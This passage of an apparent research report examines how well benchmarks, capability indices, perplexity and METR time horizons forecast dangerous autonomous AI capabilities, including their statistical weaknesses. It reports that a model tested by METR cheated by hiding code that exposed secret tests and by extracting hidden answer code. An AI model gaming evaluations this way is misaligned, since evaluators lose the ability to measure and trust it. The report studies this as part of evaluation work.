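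This is the best direct evidence in these studies that breadth predicts longer autonomous work better than a typical single test does, but it doesn't show that breadth predicts it better than depth does. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, explained 97% of the variation, more than the index did. However, only about ten models had both scores, and a sample that small can easily produce a high figure. Five other benchmarks also outperformed the index, with at most 13 models each.

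The fitted line is also steep. An increase of 0.19 in capability doubles the predicted time horizon, and the top ten models in the study were within about 0.2 of one another. Small errors in the capability index could therefore change the ranking of the leading models and substantially alter the task lengths predicted from it.

### Evidence for a second dimension

The errors of a one-number model follow a pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

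Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to benchmark scores. The first component explained about half the variance, and parallel analysis, which compares components with those from random data, gave borderline support for the second. The second component gave positive weight to tests of operating computers and doing office tasks, and negative weight to video understanding and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and GPT-5 scored lowest.

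This small dimension roughly matches the distinction between depth and autonomy. Among models of equal general capability, those that were relatively good at agentic tasks tended to be relatively weak at very hard mathematics. A forecaster who ranked these models by mathematics would have underrated some of the better agents.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for why scores on different benchmarks rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on everything, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but forecasts of danger would differ, because in the contingent world an ability that nobody pays to improve, such as avoiding detection, could stay weak while the index climbs. Epoch AI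 regards Claude's profile as weak evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as possibly stronger evidence.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) argues that the general factor is already breaking up. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among later ones. Krakauer interprets the new second dimension as "depth of search" against "breadth of recall". If correct, this interpretation would be important for this question.

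The evidence is thin. The 64% comes from four models, which Krakauer accepts is too few to confirm a second factor. When Krakauer instead added models one by one to a growing sample, the first component's share never fell below 90%. Krakauer also removed the first component from five benchmarks and found that the remaining correlations were mostly negative, with an average of −0.24. Removing the common part from five tests with nearly equal weights forces the average to about −0.25, whatever the models are like, so this result need not be the sign of specialisation hidden beneath the general factor that Krakauer took it for.

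A much larger sample doesn't settle the number of dimensions either. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark predicted held-out answers best, with an average error of 0.21, compared with 0.22 for six separate factors and 0.23 for a single general factor. Many of the entries were variants of the same few base models, so the sample holds less independent information than its size suggests.

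Including people in the comparison strengthens the case for several dimensions. Most people find ARC-AGI puzzles easy but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions. Many models show the reverse, so no single index can rank people and models correctly. A four-axis version of the ECI that includes groups of people as test-takers has separate axes for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. In August 2026, it put the best models above every human group on scientific knowledge, roughly level with skilled generalists on agentic work, and below experts on abstract puzzles.

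It also predicted held-out scores much better than a one-axis version. But only 6% of the possible scores existed, and the axes became stable only after its designers added assumptions about how human groups and successive models should rank. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

The form of the equation also matters. Like most such models, this one adds the skills together, so a strong skill can make up for a weak one. A version in which a benchmark requires every skill at once, as in the bottleneck model described earlier, failed to reach a stable solution. That failure reflects the shortage of scores more than how abilities combine in a real attack.

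### Correlations across different years

Most of these samples mix old models with new ones, which can produce a strong correlation between unrelated skills. Here are six imaginary models:

| Release year | Model | Mathematics | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | A | 10 | 20 |
| 2022 | B | 20 | 10 |
| 2024 | C | 45 | 55 |
| 2024 | D | 55 | 45 |
| 2026 | E | 80 | 90 |
| 2026 | F | 90 | 80 |

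In every year, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at using computers. Yet the correlation across all six models is 0.94, because both scores rise with time. Epoch AI warns that this effect can also inflate its own correlations. Its time-horizon data run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

Real models are less extreme than this example. When Krakauer subtracted the time trend from five benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and every correlation stayed positive. Zhu's date adjustment lowered the main factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%. So models that score above the trend for their date on one test tend to do so on others, but less reliably than the unadjusted figures suggest.

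Model size may explain part of the remaining correlation between tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) concludes that the dominant factor in a large set of leaderboard results appears to be a proxy for size. Zhu reports that removing the effect of size from those results lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

The adjusted correlations are better for comparing two models released in the same month. For predicting when the best models will reach a given level, there is reason to keep the trend, since it contains real progress. But the trend can't show which benchmark gives better warning. If a dangerous capability first appears in 2026, every score that rose steadily until then will seem to have predicted it. Choosing between depth and breadth requires cases where they led to different predictions, and pooled data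 contain few of them.

### The size of a unit

Forecasters extrapolate the ECI as if each point were worth the same. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 is as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, but the scores alone can't establish this. The equation uses an S-shaped curve, so on a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%. A curve of another shape could fit the scores about as well and put the models in nearly the same order, but with different distances between them.

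The time horizon illustrates the problem. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, so the same progress appears as a straight line on the index and as exponential growth in the time horizon. Neither scale shows the true shape of AI progress, and a forecaster who fits a straight line to each will get different dates.

Changes in the rate of progress are even harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and that growth in time horizons accelerated by 40% in October of that year. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have caused a real acceleration. But many new benchmarks of multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time. If they distinguish between new models more finely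 than older benchmarks distinguished between older models, steady progress will look like an acceleration. The time horizon also combines two kinds of tasks, very short ones and longer ones, so the two measures may share a distortion, and their agreement isn't enough to confirm that progress sped up. Ho and colleagues also tested their method for detecting accelerations on simulated histories that contained none, and it wrongly detected one in 38% of them.

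### Abilities that no test covers

Factor analysis can find only abilities on which the tested models differ. The ADeLe Team, a group of AI evaluation researchers, points out that an ability shared by every model, or lacked by every model, explains none of the differences between them. If no current model can stay hidden in a defended network, for example, they all score zero on a test of that ability, the test correlates with nothing, and the ability doesn't appear in the analysis. Abilities that nobody has built a test for are also missing. A general factor taken from today's scores therefore gives no direct information about when models will gain an ability that they all lack or that nobody tests.

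New tests sometimes fall outside the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models puzzles from Raven's matrices, a classic test of finding the missing piece of a pattern. Scores on the picture version barely correlated with the models' average on standard benchmarks (0.09) but correlated strongly with ARC-AGI-2 (0.87, from only six models). Adapting to unfamiliar patterns could be a separate ability, but weak vision is at least as likely an explanation, since the models did worse with pictures throughout and the best of them matched people on the text versions. When the researchers combined the puzzles with tests of working memory and of adjusting to changed rules, the overall score correlated with the standard average at 0.86.

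Epoch AI partly remedies this with separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber capability. The cyber index includes many benchmarks that the general one omits, so it can show hacking ability diverging from general capability, but only if someone has built the right hacking tests.

ADeLe, a method Zhou and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026, uses 18 dimensions they chose in advance instead of factors. The dimensions include attention, comprehension and several kinds of scientific knowledge. Each task is rated against written criteria for how much of each dimension it demands. The researchers build a profile of a model's abilities by recording how often it succeeds at each level of demand. They then compare the profile with a new task's demands to predict the model's chance of success.

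They tested this on 15 models by measuring the probability that a task the model solved had received a higher prediction than a task it failed. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting would score 1. Scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.88 on new questions from familiar tasks, and from 0.73 to 0.85 on tasks not used to build the predictor. The small drop is encouraging because forecasting danger requires predicting performance on tasks outside the existing tests.

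The same ratings can show what a benchmark measures. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks were designed to test with the abilities that their questions required. The best match was 40%, and nine benchmarks scored zero. An average over many such benchmarks may cover fewer abilities than their names suggest.

ADeLe suits the bottleneck question better than a single index does, because it can describe a task that demands a lot of one particular ability. But its first version was tested only on models from the generation of GPT-4o and o1, and the ADeLe Team calls for new versions to keep up with much more powerful models and agents. Researchers would still have to show that the method also predicts success over hundreds of dependent actions.

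### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026 AI companies began to argue about a different candidate for a general yardstick, one that needs no benchmark tasks at all. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by *perplexity* and use it to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text after pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. If the model gave probability $p_i$ to the fragment that actually came next at position $i$, then over $N$ fragments

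$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

Lower perplexity means better prediction. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* that the text must be new to the model, and that OpenAI uses its own internal source code.

The argument for using loss as a measure is that everything else a model does draws on what it learned in pretraining. Unlike an ordinary benchmark, loss doesn't saturate or depend on anyone's choice of tasks. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began solving open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. Under the chief scientist's proposal, companies would not cross a first limit until their methods for monitoring AI behaviour reached a concrete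 milestone. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger thezvi welcomed the measure as a good candidate for one among several.

Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss figures and two objections. The first was that each company measures loss on its own code, so the scales are not comparable. The second was that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for outputs that score well. "That may be a more dangerous path," Kaplan wrote, according to The Rupture Brief. A shared set of test texts could address the first objection but not the second.

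Kaplan's best evidence is a pair of OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, yet Anthropic's internal capability index gives them 127 and 142.5, because o1 improved after pretraining. Ho and colleagues also rate o1 higher, at 2.28 on its high reasoning setting, compared with 1.77 for GPT-4o. That gap is nearly as large as a full year of progress at the frontier, and by their formula it implies a time horizon between six and seven times as long. A forecaster who watched only perplexity would have missed the gain. The ECI does show it, but only after someone has tested the finished model.

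## Forecasts from expert-level problems and long tasks

Forecasters who doubt that average scores can predict danger can use two simpler measures, the hardest problem any model can solve and the longest task any model can finish. Both have risen so fast since 2023 that most of the tests researchers relied on in 2024 and 2025 no longer distinguish the best models from one another.

### From science exams to unsolved problems

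*GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) contains 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be hard to look up. Experts in the relevant field got 65% right, while skilled people from other fields got 34%, even with unrestricted web access and more than half an hour per question on average. GPT-4 scored 39%, and guessing would give 25%. Two years later, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.9% on GPQA Diamond, the subset with the most reliable answers.

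A high score on GPQA requires graduate-level knowledge and a few steps of reasoning. The model is given the question and four possible answers, one of which is correct, and it doesn't have to gather information or act on its answer.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses harder and more varied questions. Its 2,500 questions cover more than a hundred subjects, with topics that include hummingbird anatomy and translating a Roman tombstone inscription. Nearly a thousand specialists contributed, and the exam included a question only if the leading models of the time failed it. Scores started below 10% because of this selection, so the starting level is uninformative.

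This exam covers many subjects, so it measures breadth as well as depth. But it tests only one kind of activity, answering closed questions, and its creators accept that a high score would not by itself suggest that a model can do research autonomously. Some of its answers are also probably wrong. In 2025, FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, found that published evidence conflicted with about 29% of the answers to its text-only chemistry and biology questions. A well-informed model would therefore score well below 100% in those subjects.

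FrontierMath, which Epoch AI introduced in November 2024, consists of original problems that take specialists hours or days. Each answer is a number or another object that a program can check. At first, no model solved more than 2% of the problems. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), puts the best score at 94% by September 2026, 22 months after the benchmark was introduced.

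Unsolved problems are the obvious next test. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Later that month OpenAI released solutions to what Sophie Huiberts, an optimization researcher, calls the field's two big open problems. One solution disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns the number of steps needed to travel between corners of a high-dimensional shape.

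An open problem demands more than an exam question because nobody knows which approach will work. A model may have to pursue an idea for a long time before the idea turns out to fail, which is closer to autonomous work. However, mathematics offers unusually good feedback. OpenAI's models found the local smoothing proof on 18 October, and by the next day it had been written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

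| Test | What the model has to do | What autonomous action would add |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | recall specialist facts and reason for a few steps | finding the question and acting on the answer |
| Humanity's Last Exam | give short answers to expert questions in many subjects | carrying out a plan that depends on those answers |
| FrontierMath | solve a well-defined problem that takes a specialist hours or days | choosing the problem, and coping when conditions change |
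| Open problems | find an argument that nobody has found before | working without a reliable checker, where some mistakes are permanent |

Peak difficulty is most informative when a dangerous task contains a step that resembles mathematics, such as looking for a flaw in a widely used program. A model can search on its own computer, retry without penalty and confirm success by running the exploit, so rising FrontierMath scores might well be an early sign that models will become good at finding such flaws. The scores are a much weaker guide to whether a model can move through a live network undetected.

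Mathematics scores might still track success at long tasks, but Ho and colleagues' evidence for this came from only about ten models, so it is safer to measure performance on long tasks directly.

### How METR measures the length of a task

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Forecasters can use it to compare GPT-2 with a model from 2026, although no ordinary benchmark would suit both.

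METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them on its tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a task typically gets about four human attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person two hours and another eight counts as four hours long. For 29% of tasks, METR had no valid human times, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

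The people METR timed on each task had never seen it before. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to new hires or freelancers, and says that someone who already knew the project would probably be faster.

METR then gives the model each task six times, and a program scores each run as a success or a failure. Reviewers also look for runs where the model cheated.

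The last step is to fit a curve for each model. If $p(t)$ is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person $t$ minutes, the equation is

$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A higher $\alpha$ means a more capable model, and $\beta$ is how much the log odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At 50% the odds are even and the left side is 0. At 80% the odds are four to one and the left side is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. The two horizons are therefore

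$$t_{50} = 2^{\alpha/\beta}, \qquad t_{80} = t_{50}\times 2^{-1.39/\beta}$$

When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted that METR had put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. Those two figures imply that $\beta$ is about 0.56, so each doubling in task length multiplies the odds of success by about 0.57. The rest of the curve follows:

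| Human time | Predicted success of GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour 9 minutes | 64% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours 34 minutes | 36% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

A time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can run without help. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete.

A model with a 50% horizon may always succeed at some tasks of that length and always fail at others. In METR's tests on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This pattern limits how much an attacker gains by retrying. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance, three attempts would succeed at 88% of tasks. With METR's pattern, and a 50% chance per attempt on the mixed tasks, three attempts would succeed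 at only about 63%, and no number of attempts would raise that above two thirds.

The 80% horizon comes from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon, so it isn't a separate measure of reliability. METR's note on the limits of time horizons (2026) points out that a model improving only on very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because its successes there flatten the whole curve.

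Many dangerous tasks would require much higher reliability than 80%. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% gives a horizon of about half a minute. That number is guesswork, but it shows that a 50% horizon of two hours guarantees little about an operation that cannot tolerate a single mistake.

### What a doubling time implies

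If the horizon doubles every $d$ months, it grows by a factor of $2^{12/d}$ each year. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to early 2025, or a factor of about 3.3 a year. More recent estimates are close to 3.6 months, or a factor of about 10 a year.

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 4 minutes |
| o3 (2025) | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes |
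| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | about a working week |

(METR changed its tasks and corrected its method over this period, so the comparison is rough.)

A forecast depends heavily on the doubling time it assumes. Starting from a time horizon of five hours when Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, models would need just over five doublings to manage tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours. They would get there in late 2028 if each doubling took seven months, or in the spring of 2027 if each took 3.6 months.

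An error in the horizon itself usually matters less. If every horizon were really twice as long as METR's estimate, the forecast would move by one doubling time. But the error can be large for recent models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The top of that range is about 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or more than a year of progress at the faster rate. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the range is wide because there are few very long tasks and the human times for many of them are guesses.

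None of this establishes when a harm will occur, because the one-month task length is a round number with no special connection to any attack or piece of research.

### How reliable the numbers are

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much the results depend on the human completion times. METR treats each time as exact, even when it comes from a few people or from an estimate. Allowing for uncertainty in these times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because when many people fail a task, the times of those who succeed understate its difficulty. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

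The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. We should expect this when an error affects all tasks alike, because multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change the growth rate. A factor of 2.3 equals about 1.2 doublings, so it would shift a forecast by about four months at the faster rate or eight at the slower one.

METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler had no data to test this. If METR did, the long tasks would take an ordinary professional longer than METR's figures suggest, METR has underestimated the best models most, and the true doubling time is shorter.

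METR's equation assumes that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian question this assumption. They reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models with a method that estimates a hidden difficulty for each task, much as the ECI does for each benchmark. Allowing the relationship between difficulty and log time to curve predicted held-out results better than a straight line did.

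The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed the flat stretch sometime between GPT-4 in 2023 and o3 in 2025, so part of the acceleration that Epoch AI dates to October 2024 may come from the choice of unit.

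Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially. Their result is somewhat reassuring for current forecasts, since the latest models are well beyond the flat stretch. But the curve could bend again for tasks longer than those METR has tested, and there is little data to rule this out. Tadepalli counts 31 tasks in METR's suite that METR rates at eight hours or more, and only five have measured human times.

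Another criticism, from *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, is that METR overstates the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. Tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, and METR's figure describes a task of typical difficulty. Hard tasks lower a model's overall success rate more than easy ones raise it, so the length at which a model succeeds on 80% of all tasks is much shorter. The post adds that the correction shifts forecasts by at most about a year. This is consistent with a doubling time of 3.6 months, at which the horizon grows tenfold in about twelve months.

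METR's note on modelling assumptions (2026) describes a mistake in METR's own software settings that had made every curve slightly too flat. The flatter curves raised the 50% horizons of strong models, lowered those of weak ones and tended to lower 80% horizons across all models. METR corrected the setting in March 2026.

Together, these checks support the growth rate more than they support any single horizon. They also make the 80% horizon the less trustworthy of the two, although it is more relevant for tasks where failure has serious consequences.

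### A deep measure of one domain

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called the time horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports. But METR's tasks come almost entirely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a longer horizon does not necessarily mean a more general system. A model whose horizon grows from one hour to ten has gained depth in those fields but may not have improved in any other.

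METR has looked at other fields separately and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a public collection of mathematical programming puzzles and likewise treats the resulting horizons as summaries of one benchmark. These horizons depend on the people chosen for comparison and the kind of task.

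Within its field, though, the time horizon measures whether a model can carry out long, connected work, which FrontierMath does not. METR requires each task to be a single coherent piece of work, so a thousand one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task. Its typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. A model has to remember what it has tried and change its plan accordingly, as would an intruder in a network or a program trying to keep its own copies running.

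The tasks are still much tidier than most real work, with a clear scope, little outside context and automatic scoring. METR rates each one on sixteen kinds of "messiness", and Tadepalli reports an average of 3.2 out of 16, with no task above 8. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on the messier tasks, and METR later found that performance fell substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap in performance is far larger inside AI companies, where he estimates that 80% horizons on real work are a small fraction of those that forecasters extrapolate.

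A narrow set of tasks is also easier to train for. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, that many of them were cybersecurity contests, and that the collection they came from has been described publicly. A developer could lengthen its model's horizon by training it on such contests, which would make the horizon a worse guide to general ability. But the model would be better at hacking, so a forecaster worried about cyberattacks shouldn't dismiss the increase entirely.

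### When the tasks ran out

In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR's announcement of Time Horizon 1.1 (2026) reports that the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR's February progress report (2026) describes the new suite as already nearly saturated. In May METR began warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

In June, METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 (2026) reports that the model solved some that no earlier public model had solved, and that the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on its abilities. Without such a limit, the test can't rule out a dangerous capability.

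Cheating made the measurements still harder to interpret. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) found a higher rate of cheating than in any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model's early submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such runs. Scoring them as failures is reasonable for measuring whether the model can do the assigned work, but it may be misleading for assessing autonomy-related risk, because breaking out of the intended task is itself a useful skill for an attacker.

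Epoch AI and METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks with MirrorCode, a test of weeks-long programming projects. A model has to rebuild a real program from scratch, and some have tens of thousands of lines of code. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that the best model scored 56%.

MirrorCode's "weeks" are how long the model works, whereas METR's hours are how long a person would need, so the result is not a time horizon of several weeks. It does show that a model can keep making progress over a very long run, which suggests that poor long-term memory limits programming less than Hendrycks and colleagues expected. One likely reason is that the model can see what it has done by reading its own half-finished code, which serves as a kind of memory.

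That advantage would not carry over to every long task. Rebuilding a program also has a fixed goal, the copy can be compared with the original, and nobody tries to stop the work. A high score would show that a model has the persistence a long autonomous operation requires, but not that it can decide what to do next when the goal is vague or an opponent responds.

### METR's update of November 2026

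On 20 November 2026, METR published new results from a harder set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents them as evidence about how far AI could speed up AI research and development. The full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one. Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) gives the main results in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task the best models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

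METR found no sign of a slowdown, even with harder tasks. This matters because a trend that held only on the old suite might have reflected that suite's peculiarities. The weakness is that most of the human completion times are estimates, according to Faisal, which is understandable when a single measurement could occupy several professionals for weeks. If the estimates for the longest tasks tend to be too high, the horizons of the latest models will be too long and the trend too steep. Underestimates would have the opposite effect.

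METR also added tasks that call for judgment, where no program can check the answer. It had been moving toward such tasks for some months. METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) used Sunlight, a task in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. That evaluation and METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) both used Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a collection of rated conceptual arguments.

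In one of the judgment tasks in the November update, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The result is suggestive, but philosophical arguments have no answer key. If METR judged the scores against other people's ratings, some of the gap could be a difference in taste.

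In the second, models designed AI evaluations for METR to use in its own research, and METR's researchers scored the designs. This is a good test of the judgment that automated AI research would need, since the model has to work out what is worth measuring. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful, but that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

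These seemingly conflicting statements are compatible if the bar is a minimum standard of quality, because a design could meet it and still not be worth a researcher's time. Faisal's account supports this reading, since it gives the same ratings but describes the designs as not good enough for METR to use. Neither account explains where METR set the bar. A forecaster should conclude at most that the best models are now close to an acceptable standard, and that none had produced an evaluation METR would adopt.

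Other results from 2026 are consistent with this. On an open-ended research task, Claude Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. By September, METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 (2026) had found that model substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on a contest to train a small language model efficiently and on information from Anthropic. METR still thought the new model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain.

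The training method could plausibly explain the gap. Developers can use reinforcement learning wherever a program can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. It is much harder to reward a model for choosing a good research question when it may take months to find out whether the choice was right. If that is the reason, scores on FrontierMath, MirrorCode and METR's software tasks could keep rising for some time without much improvement in judgment.

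Judgment went from clearly below the bar to borderline above it in about a year, which is a reason not to assume that it will improve slowly. But verbal ratings at two dates are not enough to calculate a growth rate, and there are few judgment tasks. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on this kind of work to remain difficult to establish.

METR now depends more on what developers tell it. Its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 relied primarily on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR's own tests played a supporting role. Forecasts of when AI could carry out AI research alone can draw on a fast and fairly stable trend for checkable work. Such research also requires judgment, and the evidence for that is a few ratings and the developer's account.

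## Tests of adapting to unfamiliar tasks

FrontierMath, MirrorCode and most of METR's tasks give a model a clear goal, but an AI system that has broken into an unfamiliar network may first have to work out what it is looking at and what it could usefully do there. The ARC-AGI tests are the best-known attempt to measure this ability. They are hard to forecast from because scores on the latest version rose from below 1% in March 2026 to 99.9% in September.

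### How ARC-AGI separates adapting from remembering

The first version, ARC-AGI-1, came out in 2019 with the paper in which Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, each first grid might contain several green outlines, some closed and some with a gap, while each second grid is the same except that the closed outlines are filled with yellow. Most people would soon work out the rule and apply it to a new set of outlines, even if they had never seen it before.

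Every puzzle has a different rule, so remembering old answers doesn't help, and each gives too few examples for a program to learn the rule statistically. The puzzles require only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and that a closed shape has an inside. They don't require language or specialist facts.

Practice is harder to rule out. ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how a developer could get round these defences. The developer has a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers automatically, then trains it on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, few rules would be entirely new to the model. ARC Prize believes something like this has happened to its first two tests, deliberately or not. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the tests' standard number codes for colours, although the prompt mentioned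 neither the codes nor ARC-AGI. This shows that the model was familiar with the format, but not how much of its score came from practice.

ARC-AGI-3 uses games instead of puzzles, and players start without knowing the rules or the goal. According to ARC Prize, the player in a game called vc33 has to change the volumes of objects until their levels match certain heights. New players have to discover this by trying things and watching the grid change. The first level takes a person fewer than five actions and the sixth about 50, because later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones.

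The set has 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The designers excluded letters, numbers and familiar symbols. They treated a new game as too similar to an old one if a single program could solve both with half the code two separate programs would need. They designed the private games to share few mechanics with the public ones, so practice on the public games should help less.

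Playing these games is closer to autonomous action than solving grid puzzles, because the player has to explore, choose a goal and recover from mistakes. The penalty for trial and error is also relevant, since an intruder risks discovery with every wrong move. But the games don't advance until the player acts, and some have an undo button.

### How the scoring works

ARC Prize compares the number of actions a model takes on each level, $a$, with a human baseline, $h$. The score for a completed level is

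$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^{2}\right)$$

If the baseline for the sixth level of vc33 is 50 actions and a model takes 100, it scores (50/100)², or 25%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them. (The technical report prints the formula with the square outside the cap, which would allow 132%, but its text gives the maximum as 115%.)

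Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. A model that matched people on the first three levels and then got stuck would score 6/15, or 40%. The final result is the average over all games.

ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. Together with the squaring, this has a large effect on the shape of any trend:

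| Actions compared with the human baseline | Level score |
|---|---|
| 8 times as many | 0% (stopped early) |
| 4 times as many | 6% |
| Twice as many | 25% |
| The same number | 100% |

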